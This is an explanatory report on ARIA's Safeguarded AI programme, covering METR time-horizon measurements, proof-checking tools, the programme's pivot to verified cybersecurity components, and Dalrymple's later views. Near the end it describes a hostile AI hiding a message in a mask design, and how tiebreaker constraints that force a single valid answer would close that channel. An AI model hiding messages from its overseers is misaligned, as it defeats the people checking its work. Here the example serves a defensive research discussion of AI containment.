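Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

METR times skilled people on software tasks that take them from a few seconds to many hours, then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, and less often on longer ones.

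METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025, two weeks before ARIA opened Phase 1. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. At that rate, the best model in August would have reached about an hour and a half, but METR estimated more than two hours for GPT-5, which was released that month.

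Fast progress was therefore public knowledge when Dalrymple wrote the calls. Even at the older rate, the horizon would have grown about elevenfold during the organisation's two years of funding. He changed his mind because four or five models in a row had beaten his expectations. ARIA printed METR's chart beside the interview but gave no figures for his expectations, so readers cannot tell how far off they were.

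The measure covers software work, so it is only indirect evidence about modelling a power grid. A 50% success rate is far too low for an AI that runs a grid, but it matters less for one that searches for proofs, because a checker rejects the failures and the AI can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one valid proof 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model often gets stuck in the same place. But no such checker exists to catch a world model that leaves out one of the ways a power line can fail.

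The evidence for rapid progress had grown by May 2026, when Ammann published her revision of the thesis. She cited METR's updated figures from January and an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. She also cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that Epoch estimated would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

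### Which abilities arrived by default?

Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive "by default", though he did not say all of them would. His forecast has been most accurate for objective (c), safety verification, at least for mathematics and software.

In the month of ARIA's announcement, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaProof, an AI that had solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a small program check every step. AI has since gone well beyond Olympiad problems. Proofs suit AI training because the checker marks every attempt automatically. As Dalrymple pointed out, a checker is also much harder to cheat than an ordinary software test, which covers only the cases someone thought to include. AI companies therefore had good reason to develop proof-writing AI without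 ARIA's money.

Proving that software is correct used to be very slow. For example, the proof for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years and was published in 2009. AI could greatly reduce this work, but in 2026 ARIA was still paying researchers to find out whether it could do so for software and hardware in everyday use.

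Work on physical systems was further behind. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that it might not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She considered neural certificates a promising alternative and wanted the programme's software to store them, along with the counterexamples found when they fail. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham is extending probabilistic certificates to requirements about what must happen and in what order. ARIA lists his project as one of 15 active theory projects and lists seven others as closed.

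Objective (b), coherent reasoning, has a similar record. In his July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple described how an AI might reason about a very large world model without simulating it. One method is assume-guarantee reasoning. For a grid, the AI could prove that one region keeps its voltage within limits as long as its neighbour sends power within an agreed range, then prove separately that the neighbour does so. It is hard to choose limits that fit together without making the argument circular. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two researchers in the programme, published a paper in April 2026 on combining proofs of stability in this way. But Dalrymple was describing what a superintelligent AI could do with the method, so his account is not evidence that current models could use it for a whole grid.

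For objective (a), world-modelling, he admitted that there was nothing anyone could try yet. The theorists were due to publish their definition of the modelling language, hundreds of pages long, in September 2026, and he expected useful tools by the end of 2027. Part of the delay came from the unfinished definition, because even a very capable model could not write in the language without it. The organisation would have had the same problem for much of its first year.

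Work on applications also still relied heavily on people's knowledge. According to ARIA, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals in the pharmaceutical supply chain before identifying the most promising uses. The team also built a library of mathematical models. A more capable AI could turn such interviews into formal models faster, but someone would still have to notice if the professionals had left out something important.

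Ammann expects this auditing to become more important as AI takes over the search for proofs. Dalrymple thought it was possible to audit humanity's scientific understanding of the Earth this way, but that it would take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI to help them.

There is less evidence about objective (d), policy training. Ammann still wants to certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system, but only once the tools have matured. ARIA has also dropped the funding call that would have put such systems into real use.

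The forecast was strongest where AI companies could train on automatic feedback, and much weaker where the work depended on expert knowledge and human judgement. That would have been an argument for a smaller award for world models and probabilistic reasoning. Ammann's plan includes some of this work under another heading, with tools to help people and AI write models together, draw out what experts know but have not written down, and search for hidden assumptions.

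### From a closed laboratory to open tools

ARIA moved the £18m into Technical Area 1's open-source tools. Unlike the machine-learning work, these tools already had people building them. In July 2025, ARIA had signed contracts worth just over £10m in total with three software companies (Ink & Switch, Obsidian Systems and HASH), apparently for this part of the programme.

Dalrymple also widened the tools' purpose from mainly certifying the control of physical systems to also verifying software and computer chips and making groups of AI agents easier to audit. His first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI was making sophisticated attacks available to more people. He chose information technology partly because he now thought the programme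 had less time to make a difference, and researchers can test and improve software much faster than a power station.

The core of the new toolkit is a database that checks proofs as AI agents add to them. An agent could store a theorem only with a valid proof, so others could build on it without checking it again. Each agent would work on its own copy of the database, so thousands could explore different approaches at once. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected the gains to come from "a million geniuses in a data center" rather than one supremely intelligent system.

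The old plan would have kept the organisation's training methods secret. But in November 2025, Dalrymple invited frontier laboratories to train their models on ARIA's tools and examples. He called this a "win-win", since better models would make the tools more useful.

The tools had always been open, but Dalrymple changed his attitude to what AI companies might do with them. Under the old plan, he would have considered a method that made commercial models better at proving things a leak, whereas he now hoped for such a result. The change makes sense if those models were going to acquire the ability anyway, because secrecy would then have protected very little. Harmful specifications remain a danger under the new plan.

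Cancelling the organisation also left the toolkit without its planned maintainer. In her thesis, Ammann listed the tools' long-term maintenance, standards and governance among the questions ARIA had yet to answer.

In 2026 ARIA extended the change of direction to Technical Area 3, which was meant to put the gatekeeper into real use. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end but cancelled the second round of funding for physical systems. ARIA explained that rapid progress in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". "Dual-use" means useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes.

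ARIA did not spell out its argument, but it seems to have been that public access to the most dangerous models made defending against attackers more urgent. If developers had kept such models off the open market, a gatekeeper could have been the main way for a grid operator or a hospital to benefit from them. Once anyone could use them through an ordinary chat service, a gatekeeper could still make one operator's system safe, but it could not keep the models' abilities away from attackers.

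ARIA put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had set aside for the single organisation. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. In the current call, each team works in eight-week cycles to build a component with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate red team then attacks the component. Companies, universities and non-profits can apply.

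HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent for this kind of test. It used verified components such as seL4 on real vehicles, including a helicopter, and they held up under sustained attack. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple announced his pivot.

### Dalrymple's later view

Ammann took over as programme director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In her thesis in May, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and she aimed to make society more resilient instead.

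In July, Dalrymple said he still believed in the engineering. He thought people could contain a superintelligent AI for another 20 or 30 years and get useful work out of it, provided they gave it problems with only one correct answer.

His example was a protective mask. A proof can show that a design meets limits on cost, weight and filtration, but thousands of designs might meet them, and a hostile AI could choose one that carried a hidden message. The engineers would therefore add perhaps 50 tiebreakers in order of priority, such as the smoothest shape and the most even curvature, until only one design was best. The AI would have to prove that it had chosen that design. He guessed that tasks of this kind produce 5% to 12% of GDP, far less than people could hope to gain from unrestricted AI.

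He no longer assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to work this way. One reason he gave was that the Chinese state was trying to make the advanced chip-making machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply, as Reuters reported at the end of 2025. If China's leaders believed this might succeed, he argued, they had little reason to accept a slowdown. He also thought that governments and companies had become less worried about catastrophe since 2024, and that some would now rather race than have everyone slow down. This fits the model in his original thesis, in which the agreement collapses if the players think mainstream AI is fairly safe.

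These events came too late to explain the cancellation. Reuters published its report after ARIA had announced the decision, and ARIA said in the announcement that its belief in the programme's vision had not changed. Dalrymple's estimate of the risk has also fallen, to below 5%, because he now expects many advanced AIs to be well disposed towards people. He hopes these AIs will use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against any AIs that are not well disposed.

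He still thought a narrower international agreement was feasible. He said the United States and China could restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations because this would still let them compete with each other.
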